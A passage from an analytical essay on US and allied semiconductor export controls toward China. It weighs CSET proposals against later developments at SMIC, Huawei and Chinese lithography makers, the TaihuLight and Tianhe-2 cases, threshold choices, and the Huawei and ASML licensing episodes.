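The limit seems to have roughly held, though SMIC may since have gone a little further. Its most advanced chip in late 2025 was the Kirin 9030 Pro, which Huawei put in its Mate 80 Pro phone. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which compared the chip's performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone and put its architecture several generations behind those of Apple, Samsung and Qualcomm. Phones from 2022 came out two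 years after the first 5 nm chips, so similar performance could mean that SMIC is now somewhere beyond 7 nm, but it could also be the result of better design. Transistor density would be a better test than speed, and node names are too loosely defined to settle how far SMIC has advanced.

### Yields, and why phones are easier than AI chips

An immersion machine can print the features of chips down to about 28 nm in one exposure. To make 7 nm chips, SMIC has to expose the finest layers several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so a fab can make 7 nm chips and still produce few that work.

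SMIC does not publish its yields (the share of chips that work) at these nodes. Whatever they are, they matter more for AI chips than for phone chips, because AI chips are larger. A simple standard model is

yield = e^(−A × D),

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Suppose that D is 0.5, which is an invented figure. A phone processor of 1 cm² then has a yield of 61 percent. An AI chip of 6 cm², about the size of Nvidia's P100, has a yield of 5 percent. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 700 cm², so it gives around 425 good phone chips but only about six good AI chips.

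Manufacturers can sell more of the AI chips they make by switching off the faulty parts. If the fab halves its defects, the yield of AI chips also rises from 5 to 22 percent, which more than quadruples output, while the yield of phone chips rises only to 78 percent. Huawei's 100 million products are therefore a poor guide to how many AI chips SMIC can make.

### Huawei's AI chips and Chinese memory

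At an event in September 2026, Huawei brought forward its next AI training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027 and promised a new chip every year through 2029, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei also admitted at the event that it could not keep up with demand. Its chips still trail Nvidia's best, as The Straits Times reported in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

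The new schedule mostly reflects Huawei's ability to design chips, which the CSET analysts already rated highly. The shortage may be better evidence of China's ability to manufacture them, but it is imperfect evidence because American companies cannot get enough chips either.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, also said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). American rules keep Nvidia's best products out of that market, so Huawei can lead there without matching them.

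Sales figures also don't show where the chips were made. An Ascend chip may contain a processor from old TSMC stock, or one that an intermediary ordered from a foreign foundry. Only the processors that SMIC made are evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency. Without separate figures for SMIC's processors, nobody can use Ascend sales to measure how far China has caught up in manufacturing.

Memory may limit Ascend output as much as processors do. ChangXin (CXMT), the leading Chinese maker of DRAM, announced in September 2026 that it was mass-producing its fifth generation, starting with two low-power chips (LPDDR5X) of a type used in phones. This bears out the 2021 view that ordinary memory would not remain a chokepoint for long. High-bandwidth memory is harder to make, but Huawei says it has developed its own for the Ascend line. That would be a real advance, though the announcement alone does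 not show how many stacks Huawei can make. The CSET papers contain no dated forecast for high-bandwidth memory.

### Domestic immersion machines

In January 2021, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main lithography firm, was planning a 28 nm immersion machine. It was due for delivery in 2021 or 2022, according to Chinese press reports. Khan doubted the machine would be very useful at first and expected it to process wafers less than a third as fast as the leading machines.

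Production started about four years late. In July 2026 Reuters identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 that had absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. Aishengna's registered capital was seven billion yuan, or about $1 billion. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and that the first ones would go to SMIC, ChangXin and the foundry Hua Hong.

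Reuters's source called this mass production but said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. ASML makes about 130 a year (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). If each Chinese machine is a third as fast as an ASML machine, the 20 planned for 2027 would do the work of fewer than seven of ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan similarly said that building a few machines is different from building ones that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

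The machines may also depend on foreign parts. According to Stanciuc, the leading Chinese immersion machine uses lenses that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML. If the production models need the same lenses, Aishengna's output could depend on how many it can get without buying them from Zeiss.

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, had predicted that China would produce immersion machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treated that forecast as already overtaken by the news. But a first batch of five machines is not commercial scale, so the forecast could still be right.

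Khan forecast in December 2019 that China would not build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, but did not define "competitive". If it means able to win customers from ASML in an open market, the forecast looks likely to come true, with three years left. But Chinese fabs don't have an open market, so a domestic machine only needs to be better than no machine. China could reach that lower standard before December 2029, and it is the more relevant one for judging an export control.

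### The EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine. The machine had not made any chips by August 2026, according to James. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China was developing its own EUV lithography.

That month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, also presented an EUV light source. The company says 90 percent of its components are made in China. According to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, the source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, and the main obstacles are output power and long-term stability. A weaker source takes longer to deliver the dose of light the resist needs, so the machine prints fewer wafers an hour.

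Even on the company's own schedule, the light source would be ready between late 2029 and late 2031, around the time Khan's ten years end. A complete machine also needs mirrors, a vacuum system and a mechanism that positions the wafer precisely, and then fabs have to learn to use it. If China took as long as ASML did to get from a first machine to mass production, its 2025 prototype would lead to usable machines in about 2035. China could be quicker, because its engineers know the method works and it can hire people who have seen it done, or slower, because ASML had the help of the best suppliers in several countries.

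*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that South Korean specialists doubted China would have a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suggested that China was publicising prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that the restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to pressure on state-funded projects to show results. China had earlier announced an argon fluoride machine, but Ahn had yet to hear of any fab using it for mass production.

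Khan's EUV forecast therefore remains open until January 2031, though the evidence so far supports it. The prototype gives some reason to doubt the forecast's second half, that China might never succeed.

### Did the controls slow China down or speed it up?

IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* argues that the controls have "significantly set back" China's AI chipmaking. CSIS's *Double-Edged Sword* paper on equipment argues that the controls have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to do without American tools. Both could be right, since IAPS is describing what Chinese fabs can make now and CSIS is describing how hard China is trying to replace its suppliers.

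Suppose, for illustration, that without controls China would keep buying foreign machines and take 20 years to build good ones of its own. With controls, it would get no foreign machines but would work harder and succeed in 12 years. The controls would hold China back for those 12 years, but the allies would lose their leverage eight years earlier. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much the first 12 years matter. People who expect AI to change the balance of power soon will be more willing to accept it than people who expect a long rivalry.

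The real numbers are harder to find, but the Chinese effort clearly began before the controls. China's national chip fund invested in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015, and Naura received its $1.3 billion a year before the broad American rules of October 2022.

The controls may still have accelerated China's effort to make its own tools. In *Rewiring the Chip Landscape*, CSET, which had proposed controls on equipment, described Chinese toolmakers as "incentivized by U.S. and allied restrictions" as well as supported by the state. According to its data, Chinese firms' share of the market for machines that polish wafers flat rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023. The timing is consistent with fabs turning to local suppliers once they could no longer count on American ones, but subsidies were also rising, and these machines are simpler than most chipmaking tools.

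CSIS's *The True Impact* argues the opposite by comparing different tools. China progressed most in sectors with no export controls, it argues, which suggests that controls do not drive progress. But governments choose which tools to control. Khan had advised them to restrict only items that China could not make, and the United States had already dropped dry etching tools from its list because China could make them. Controlled tools would therefore show less progress even if the controls had no effect.

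Lithography has been under the tightest restrictions for longest, but it may not be a better test, because the machines take so long to develop that a lack of sales cannot rule out a large effort already under way. In July 2025, CSET found that China had made little progress in lithography over five years, as *China Faces 'Critical Chokepoint' in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says* (Fang, 2025) reported. A year later, Aishengna was building immersion machines. A lack of EUV sales will be similarly inconclusive for some years.

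The "turbocharged" argument also covers two different outcomes. A Chinese fab that replaces an American tool with a Japanese one hurts the American supplier but still depends on a US ally. Only a switch to a Chinese tool brings China closer to self-sufficiency.

Khan expected controls to provoke more subsidies, more recruitment of foreign experts and more hacking. But Khan also thought China might find replacing every advanced tool at once so daunting that it would give up and import chips instead. Importing was realistic only while foreign chips stayed on sale. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted advanced AI chips as well as the tools, so Chinese companies have a stronger reason to keep trying than they would have had under the 2020 proposal.

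## Choosing what to restrict, at which technology level and in what order

The 2020 papers recommended that chips stay on sale at first. Flynn wanted governments to control chipmaking equipment strictly before they considered broad controls on AI chips. Khan and Flynn added that chip controls might be unwise until the equipment controls had limited what Chinese fabs could make. Until then, officials would block chip sales only for particular buyers and uses, such as military ones.

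The reason for this order is that a Chinese fab needs both customers and machines to replace a foreign chip. Banning only chips gives the fab customers, because Chinese companies can no longer buy from Nvidia, and the fab can still import machines. If only equipment is banned, the fab can't get the machines, and few customers will choose a worse local chip while Nvidia's are on sale.

Those customers may matter more to Chinese chipmakers than the state does. Khan put China's chip subsidies at $15 billion a year and private Chinese spending on American and allied chips in the hundreds of billions. The second figure is uncertain because many of the chips China imports are re-exported inside phones and computers. Khan cites one estimate that the chips consumed in China are worth less than $100 billion a year. Even that could be about six times the subsidies, and a ban would redirect some of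 it to Chinese suppliers.

Restricting chipmaking equipment before chips would not by itself slow Chinese AI while China kept importing chips. It would preserve the option of restricting chips later, but people who expect the most important AI systems to arrive soon may not want to wait.

CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China*, from May 2020, made a similar recommendation with a different aim. It advised the United States to block equipment sales to Chinese-owned firms but keep selling them ordinary mass-produced chips. It said that the United States could slow China's chip industry but not stop it, and that the goal should be to keep the American industry strong. It also pointed out that Chinese firms could get around a chip ban by designing replacements and having TSMC make them. Controls on equipment for Chinese fabs would not prevent that, so a chip ban would also have to cover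 chips made in Taiwan.

### TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A

Flynn's main evidence that chip bans backfire was the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. According to Flynn, China built it with its own processors because export controls stopped Intel from supplying Xeon chips. Flynn added that the controls gave the Chinese processor industry technical experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel would otherwise have earned.

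This account, which other CSET papers repeat in shorter form, seems to confuse two supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) named China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The bureau was concerned about the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which it linked to work on nuclear explosives. TaihuLight was in Wuxi. The United States listed the Wuxi centre only in April 2021, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), almost five years after TaihuLight first topped the world ranking.

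TaihuLight's builders had already used an earlier Chinese processor from the same ShenWei family in a 2011 machine called BlueLight. Feldman (2016) wrote in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* that the embargo on Intel's chips "probably didn't impact the TaihuLight timeline", because the machine was already due to get the new ShenWei chips.

Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, is a better example of import substitution. NUDT had planned to upgrade it with Intel's newest Xeon Phi chips, accelerators that work beside the main processors and do much of the arithmetic. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship them, according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*. The department then refused the licence, and NUDT used its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, instead.

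The replacement worked, but it was slower than the Intel accelerator NUDT had wanted. Each Matrix-2000 could perform about 2.5 trillion calculations per second, compared with roughly 3 trillion for that accelerator and 1 trillion for the old Intel one. Feldman (2017) reported in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* that the Matrix-2000 and other improvements were set to raise the machine's peak performance from 54.9 to 95 quadrillion calculations per second. The upgraded machine still used Intel chips as its main processors.

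The upgrade was also about two years late. NUDT had planned to finish it by the end of 2015. In September 2017 it was about a quarter complete and was expected to be fully operational that November, according to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator and Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017).

The ban probably gave NUDT a reason to finish the Matrix-2000 chip and rely on it, but it probably did not start the project. The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* inferred in 2015 that NUDT had been working on the chip for some time, and WikiChip also dates the planning to before the ban.

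CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* instead attributes the same ban's failure mainly to evasion. It reports that NUDT obtained the latest Xeon chips through shell companies and went on to build leading supercomputers with them. On this account, better enforcement would have mattered more than a different order of controls.

The supercomputers are therefore weak evidence for a general rule, because they show only that a state laboratory with enough money can replace a foreign processor in a single machine. TaihuLight needed 40,960 processors, and nobody had to sell them to customers who could have bought something else. A company that wants to replace Nvidia has to make far more chips and persuade programmers to leave CUDA, the Nvidia software that most of them use.

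The case is also weak evidence on whether equipment controls would have prevented the substitution, because it is unclear who manufactured TaihuLight's processors. Flynn acknowledged this in an endnote, citing one source that names SMIC as the manufacturer. SMIC imported much of its equipment from the United States, so if it made the processors, strict equipment controls might have stopped it. If a foreign foundry made them, controls on equipment for Chinese fabs would have made no difference.

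### Does selling chips to China prevent substitution?

The argument against chip bans returned in 2025, when the United States effectively banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip. *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, objected that the ban would speed up China's efforts to build a self-sufficient chip industry.

Others doubt that continued sales would slow those efforts. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that China buys foreign chips and invests in its own at the same time. Because the Chinese government knows that the United States could cut off supplies at any time, a pause in the restrictions gives it no reason to stop subsidising local firms. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* notes that by 2015 China had adopted the goal of replacing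 imported chips. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* goes furthest, calling for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Both sides could be right, because the government and private companies decide separately. Beijing will probably pay its subsidies whether or not Nvidia sells to China. But an internet company that needs chips will usually buy the best ones available. Before the 2022 restrictions, Nvidia had an estimated 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, according to *Choking off China's Access*. Chinese designers had trouble winning customers, which made it harder for them to improve. Foreign sales can therefore slow Chinese chip firms even if they don't change the government's plans.

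A more serious problem for the 2020 proposal is that officials had to keep chips sold for civilian use from reaching the military. CSET researchers later examined 21,088 Chinese military procurement contracts from April to November 2020, and every AI chip purchase they found specified an American product. *Blocking China's Access* says that American companies reliably followed the rules, but resellers inside China supplied the military anyway.

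Equipment is much harder to divert than chips. *Managing Semiconductor Exports* found no case of diversion in more than 20 years of equipment sales to American firms' plants in China. This difference supports starting with equipment, but also suggests that selling chips to civilians while denying them to the military was less practical than the CSET papers assumed. In October 2022, the United States restricted advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them at the same time.

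### Khan's decision procedure

In January 2021 Khan set out three goals for governments to pursue in order. They would first try to slow the building of advanced Chinese fabs. If they could not agree on controls to do this, or the controls failed, they would try to slow Chinese chip design. If either effort kept China dependent on imports, they would control who in China could get advanced chips and for what uses.

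| Goal | What governments could control |
|---|---|
| 1. Slow the building of fabs | 1A: lithography machines<br>1B: other chipmaking tools<br>1C: both<br>2: photomasks, photoresists and mask-making machines<br>3: design software that supports Chinese fabs |
| 2. Slow chip design | 4A: software for Chinese chip designers<br>4B: licensed blocks of circuitry<br>5: leading fabs' process details, which Chinese software firms need |
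| 3. Control access to chips | 6A: chips from American, Taiwanese and South Korean fabs<br>6B: chips made abroad with controlled equipment or software<br>6C: chips made abroad with controlled circuit designs<br>7: circuit designs exported to China<br>8: cloud computing |

Controlling lithography alone would be the simplest way to slow China's fabs. Only the Netherlands and Japan would have to restrict the main machines, and a fab that cannot buy them has little use for the other tools on the same production line. But China could then concentrate its subsidies on lithography and, if it succeeded, import everything else.

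If the Dutch refused to take part, the United States and Japan could lead controls on other tools, such as those for atomic layer etching (removing material in extremely thin layers), ion implantation and inspection. Khan expected these controls to be more complicated and to stay effective for less time, because China had better prospects of making such tools itself. Many of these tools are also used for both old and new nodes, so officials would have to judge each sale by the fab it was going to.

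Controlling all the important tools would be the most complicated choice, but China would have to replace every one of them. Khan also thought it would help with diplomacy. The United States does not make immersion or EUV machines, so a ban on lithography alone would ask the Dutch and Japanese to restrict their products while American firms appeared to give up nothing. (In practice the American firms would lose sales too, since Chinese fabs would stop buying the tools that go with the missing lithography machines.)

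Under Option 3, American design-software firms would refuse to support the newest Chinese manufacturing processes. Each fab gives design-software firms a process design kit, a set of files describing what its manufacturing process can do. Engineers need software that supports the kit to design a chip for that fab. Without support from American firms, the Chinese fabs could have working machines but no designs to make. An ordinary export control might not apply, because the Chinese fab sends information to the American firm and may receive none in return. Khan thought the government might need other legal powers.

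Khan ranked controls on chip design second because they were more likely to fail and to hurt American companies. Chinese engineers can pirate design software, especially programs that already run on their own computers. Khan therefore suggested narrow limits, such as restricting software features for designing leading-edge AI training chips. Option 5 was less risky because it would only prevent Chinese software firms from supporting the newest processes at TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and those chipmakers would lose little business.

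The right controls on chips depend on what China still cannot do. If it lacks advanced fabs, governments can restrict the chips it buys from abroad, including those its own engineers design and TSMC makes. If it has advanced fabs but cannot design good chips, governments also have to keep foreign designs from reaching those fabs, which is the purpose of option 7. If it can both design and make advanced chips, restricting imports will achieve little. Khan's procedure therefore depends on success at an earlier stage, and a government that starts with chips skips the step meant to keep China from replacing imported chips with its own.

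### Cloud computing and the proposal to monitor AI chips

A Chinese company can use an advanced chip without importing it, by renting time on one in a foreign data centre. Only data crosses the border, so export controls on chips did not apply. Khan gives the example of a Chinese organisation that sets up a shell company in the United States, buys computing time in the shell company's name and connects through servers that hide its own location.

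Khan wanted cloud companies to check the identity and plans of anyone buying more than a large, unspecified amount of computing power. Renting chips to a customer could require a licence if exporting the same chips to that customer would. Ordinary customers would fall below the threshold, but a buyer could avoid it by splitting one large purchase among several accounts, so the rule's effectiveness would depend largely on whether the cloud company could tell that the accounts belonged together. Khan left open which law could support the rule.

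In the same paper, Khan proposed monitoring sales of AI chips as a form of AI governance. The proposal covers the leading-edge chips needed to train the most advanced systems at a reasonable cost: GPUs and FPGAs built for servers, and custom chips for training. Sellers would report who bought the chips, which types and how many. They would report exports to countries of concern, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between owners inside a country of concern.

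Governments would use these reports to decide whether to restrict military users, or developers whose unsafe or unethical AI work might push rivals to neglect safety to keep up. The proposal thus treats chips as a way to identify who can train advanced AI, as well as a way to stop them.

Khan considered several legal routes. The foreign direct product rule was the simplest and most powerful, and it could cover chips from foreign fabs. Controls on chip designs would also reach most of the market, since American firms designed all the server GPUs and FPGAs and most of the training chips. But these controls would miss any chip that a Chinese firm designed and had TSMC make.

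The reports on transfers inside China would be the most useful and the hardest to obtain. Nvidia knows its direct customers, but when a Chinese reseller passes a chip to a third company, American officials have to rely on the reseller to report it. The resellers who supplied the Chinese military had strong reasons not to report those sales.

### Four possible thresholds

Controls on equipment also need a technical limit, and Khan compared four nodes that could serve as one. Each limit would deny China the equipment for making chips at that node or a more advanced one.

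| Threshold | Equipment typical of these nodes | Projected equipment sales in China, 2021 | Khan's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | Mostly immersion lithography | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective in the near term, because China already had substantial capacity |
| 28 nm | Immersion lithography and tools for new transistor materials | $7.5 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
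| 16 nm | Tools for advanced transistor structures | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm | EUV lithography | None | Highly effective in the long term, but perhaps with too little impact |

A good threshold must be old enough that the chips China can still make are much worse than the best, and new enough that China cannot soon build the tools itself. In December 2019, Khan suggested 45 or 65 nm. A Chinese firm was already developing 90 nm lithography machines, so a limit at 90 nm would have encouraged China to replace foreign machines with its own. Chips made at 90 nm were also too slow and inefficient for AI to be much of a security concern. By January 2021, Khan called 45 nm the boldest choice and 28 or 16 nm more sustainable.

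Moving the limit from 28 to 16 nm would spare $6.4 billion of the $7.5 billion in affected sales, or about 85 percent, which helps explain the appeal of 16 nm. But the cost penalty for doing without 5 nm chips would fall from 13 times to five times. Moving the limit again to 5 nm would spare the remaining $1.1 billion and cut the penalty to less than double.

The $1.1 billion forecast covers a single year, when China had barely begun to make chips at these nodes. Khan and Flynn cited a projection that 14 nm production would grow from 7 percent of Chinese fabs' revenue in 2020 to nearly 15 percent by 2023. If the fabs had kept expanding, a 16 nm limit would have affected more sales each year.

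Khan also saw the threshold as something to negotiate over. The United States could offer to relax its controls to 16 nm and a few core technologies if China ended its chip subsidies, and impose stricter ones if it refused.

### Why denying EUV machines was not enough

These figures matter most for lithography. In January 2021 the Netherlands was withholding EUV machines from China, but Chinese fabs could still buy immersion machines. Khan expected the EUV ban to hold Chinese fabs at 7 nm, but estimated that this would less than double the cost of computing, so a developer with enough money could pay the difference. To impose a serious penalty, the allies also had to deny China the means to make 7 nm chips, and the plan for doing that through lithography depended on restricting immersion machines.

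The estimate may understate the penalty for China because it assumes a well-run foundry. A Chinese fab that produces many faulty 7 nm chips will pay more for each working one. The penalty should also grow if leading foundries keep advancing while China stays at 7 nm, but more slowly than it once would have, because the cost per transistor has almost stopped falling at the newest nodes. Even so, an EUV ban alone was a weak control by the standards of 2021.

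Immersion machines make it difficult to set a limit between 28 and 5 nm, because a fab can use the machine it bought for 28 nm chips to make 14 or 7 nm chips. Khan described lithography as highly specific to particular nodes, which is fair for EUV but not for immersion. A ban on immersion machines would also stop most new 28 nm production, but without one, governments have to enforce a 16 nm limit in some other way.

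For tools that serve many nodes, Khan proposed granting licences for older fabs and denying them for fabs at 16 nm or below. Governments could also require inspections, or refuse licences to any company that owned an advanced fab until it sold that fab. Khan thought there was little risk that a Chinese firm would secretly move the machines, since they fill rooms, break easily and usually need the manufacturer's help to install. But a firm can also misuse a machine without moving it, by upgrading the production line around it, so inspectors would have to keep coming back.

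### How much capacity would China lose?

To estimate what effect their preferred 45 nm limit could eventually have, in April 2020 Khan and Flynn removed all of China's capacity at 45 nm and below from their 2019 figures. They assumed that the fabs would shut down as their machines wore out, and expected Taiwan, South Korea and the United States to replace the lost capacity.

| China's share of world capacity | Before | After | Portion of China's capacity lost |
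|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 15.2% | 10.6% | About 30% |
| Transistors per month | 3.0% | 0.2% | About 93% |

The transistor share falls much further than the wafer share because advanced wafers carry far more transistors. The lost fabs account for 4.6 percentage points of wafers and 2.8 points of transistors, or about 0.6 points of transistors per point of wafers. The remaining fabs account for 10.6 points of wafers and 0.2 points of transistors, or about 0.02 per point. An average wafer from the lost fabs therefore carries around 30 times as many transistors as one from the remaining fabs, a difference of about five generations. Because 0.2 is rounded, the true multiple could be anywhere from about 25 to 45.

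China would thus keep most of its ability to make simple chips for cars and appliances but lose nearly all of its ability to make advanced ones, which is roughly what a narrow control should do. The calculation probably overstates the loss, though, because of how Khan and Flynn counted mixed and planned sites. Their "before" figure includes some 14 nm capacity that did not yet exist, and their "after" figure leaves out older production lines that could survive at the same sites.

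The larger uncertainty is whether the machines would wear out. Khan and Flynn assumed that Chinese firms could not maintain them well enough without foreign repair services. They based this on the large market for refurbished equipment, which they took as a sign that repairs are difficult and expensive. That evidence is indirect, and it concerns buyers who can replace a machine instead of repairing it. A Chinese fab with no other source of machines would try much harder to keep its old ones running, for example by taking parts from some to repair others.

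The assumption also depends on how governments write the rules. Khan noted in 2021 that governments would have to control technical data about the machines as well as the machines, or American, Japanese and Dutch firms could keep offering repairs. The projection does not include a date by which China would lose the capacity.

This uncertainty affects the choice of threshold. A 45 nm limit removes capacity that China already has if old machines soon fail, but if they last, it mainly stops new construction and leaves China with a large stock of immersion machines. Khan's later doubts that existing capacity would be lost may be one reason for the move towards 28 and 16 nm. Controls on photoresists, which fabs must keep buying, could shrink that capacity sooner.

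The projection also covers only Chinese-owned fabs. Khan and Flynn suggested that governments could keep supplying existing foreign-owned fabs in China if the owners obeyed the controls on chips and did not upgrade or expand the fabs. With that exemption, China's share of the world's transistor production would fall from 6.1 to 3.3 percent, and foreign-owned fabs would make more than nine-tenths of what remained.

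## Reaching foreign-made goods and bringing in allies

The lithography machines that Khan most wanted governments to restrict were Dutch and Japanese, and the leading foundry was Taiwanese. Ordinary American export controls apply to goods that leave the United States. To keep a Dutch machine or a Taiwanese chip out of China, American officials had to either claim legal authority over goods made abroad or get a foreign government to impose its own controls. Between 2018 and 2020, they claimed such authority to restrict sales to Huawei and tried to persuade the Dutch government to impose controls.

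### One chip made in Taiwan

If a company in Shenzhen designs a processor worth $100 and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, two American rules might apply when TSMC ships it to China. Khan described both in October 2020.

The de minimis rule applies to a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. For chips going to China, the threshold was 25 percent for memory chips and for kinds of chip the United States did not control, and zero for other controlled chips. If a $100 processor is of an uncontrolled kind and contains $3 of controlled American materials, the share is 3 percent and the rule does not apply. If it is an FPGA, which the United States did control, the same $3 is enough for the rule to apply.

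The de minimis rule leaves out most of the American contribution to a chip made in Taiwan. Designs do not count towards the American share once they are part of a physical product. When the American firm AMD sends a CPU design to Taiwan for manufacture, the rule does not cover the finished chips, however much of their value comes from AMD's work. The machines that made the chips don't count either, because they are not part of the product.

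The foreign direct product rule can cover a chip with no American content if the manufacturer used specified American technology, software or equipment to make it. TSMC's fabs use many American deposition, etching and inspection tools, so the rule might seem to cover everything TSMC makes.

In 2019 the rule covered very little. Its general version counted only American inputs that were themselves highly controlled, which excluded etching and inspection tools because the United States did not restrict their sale to China. The finished product also had to be of a controlled kind, and most processors were not. TSMC could therefore ship the $100 processor to Shenzhen without an American licence.

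Adding the Shenzhen company to the Entity List would not have changed this. A listing requires suppliers to get a licence for goods already under American jurisdiction, but it doesn't extend that jurisdiction to other goods.

### Huawei, 2019 to 2020

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, with a presumption that export license applications would be denied. This immediately affected direct exports from America. Synopsys stopped sending Huawei updates to its design software, and Huawei could not get equivalent software in China. A representative of Empyrean, China's top design-software firm, told reporters that the company wanted to help but couldn't, and compared it to a car seller whose customer wants a rocket.

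The listing did much less to stop Huawei from getting chips. Several American chip firms stopped supplying Huawei, but others got around the listing by making their chips abroad, so for a year it favoured companies that manufactured outside the United States. TSMC also kept making the chips that Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed, which met about a fifth of Huawei's needs.

In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a foreign direct product rule for Huawei alone. This version covered chips that Huawei or HiSilicon had designed and that were made abroad with American chipmaking tools, including ordinary types that any Chinese fab could buy without a licence. Huawei could still buy chips that another company had designed, so in August the bureau extended the rule to any chip made with the specified American technology if Huawei was a party to the sale.

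The table shows when TSMC needed an American licence to supply Huawei, assuming an ordinary processor with little American content.

| Rules in force | Chip designed by Huawei | Chip designed by another company |
|---|---|---|
| General rules only | No | No |
| Entity List, from May 2019 | No | No |
| First Huawei product rule, from May 2020 | Yes | No |
| Wider Huawei product rule, from August 2020 | Yes | Yes |

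TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei after the May announcement and stopped shipping in mid-September, when a grace period for chips already in production ran out. Huawei's orders had included the Ascend 910 training chip.

The United States had stopped a sale between Taiwan and China without asking Taiwan's government to pass a law. TSMC complied because it could not run an advanced fab without American tools, and defying the rule would have risked its supply of them. TSMC was also planning a fab in the United States with American government support. American firms held less than half of the equipment market, but that was enough to give American officials this power because a fab needs every type of tool.

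### Why Huawei is a limited precedent

Huawei was one customer with a known name, known subsidiaries and its own chip designs, so TSMC could find Huawei's orders in its own records. A rule against a whole country requires a foundry to know where every customer's chips will end up, including chips sold to a trading company in a third country. The foundry also loses all its Chinese customers instead of one, so it and its government have much more reason to resist.

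Huawei also had time to prepare. It had been stockpiling American components for a year before the 2019 listing, and it had another year before the first product rule. Khan wrote in October 2020 that Huawei might run out of chips. It survived, and by 2023 it was selling phones with 7 nm processors from SMIC. The United States had cut Huawei off from the world's best foundry while SMIC could still import most of the machines it needed. Flynn had warned in February 2020 that restricting chips before equipment would have this kind of result.

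The bureau added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, but on easier terms than Huawei. The presumption of denial applied only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Few tools fit that description, since fabs use most of them at several nodes. Officials reviewed applications for most other goods case by case. The listing also had no product rule like Huawei's, so it did little to stop Dutch and Japanese toolmakers from supplying SMIC.

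Foreign firms sometimes went further than the law required. After the United States listed Fujian Jinhua in 2018, executives at several Japanese toolmakers, including Tokyo Electron, said they would not sell to Chinese firms on the list. They cited "fairness" and the risk of an American backlash if they took business from American competitors. Khan suggested that ASML may have pulled its engineers out of Jinhua because its machines were of little use in a plant without American deposition, etching and inspection tools.

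The Japanese firms lost only one customer through this restraint, so it is weak evidence of whether they would have given up most of their Chinese sales without a Japanese law requiring it. When governments did begin to restrict the whole Chinese industry, firms kept selling what their own governments allowed.

### ASML's EUV licence

In 2018 SMIC bought an EUV machine from ASML. ASML said it had the export licence it needed, but it had a backlog of orders, and the licence expired before the machine shipped. Also in 2018, the Trump administration began working with the Dutch government to block EUV sales to China (CNAS, 2026). In 2019 the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence, and the machine had still not been delivered when Khan wrote about the case in October 2020.

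Khan noted that ASML's equipment incorporates American components and intellectual property, which gave the United States some legal leverage. But under the de minimis rule's usual 25 percent threshold, US export controls would have covered a $100 million machine only if more than $25 million of its value came from controlled American parts. The United States avoided that question by persuading the Dutch government, which could refuse the sale under its own law.

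The Netherlands was able to block sales of EUV machines because they were already on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list. ASML needed a Dutch licence to export them, and the government only had to withhold it. The list's 45 nm formula left out immersion machines, so the government would have needed a new rule to stop those sales.

Refusing the EUV licence also cost the Dutch fairly little. ASML had more orders for EUV machines than it could fill, so it could sell SMIC's machine to someone else, and it had no established EUV business in China to lose. The refusal is good evidence that the Dutch would cooperate on a single cutting-edge product, but weaker evidence that they would give up a large existing trade in immersion machines, which Khan also wanted them to restrict.

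### Why Khan wanted a smaller forum than Wassenaar

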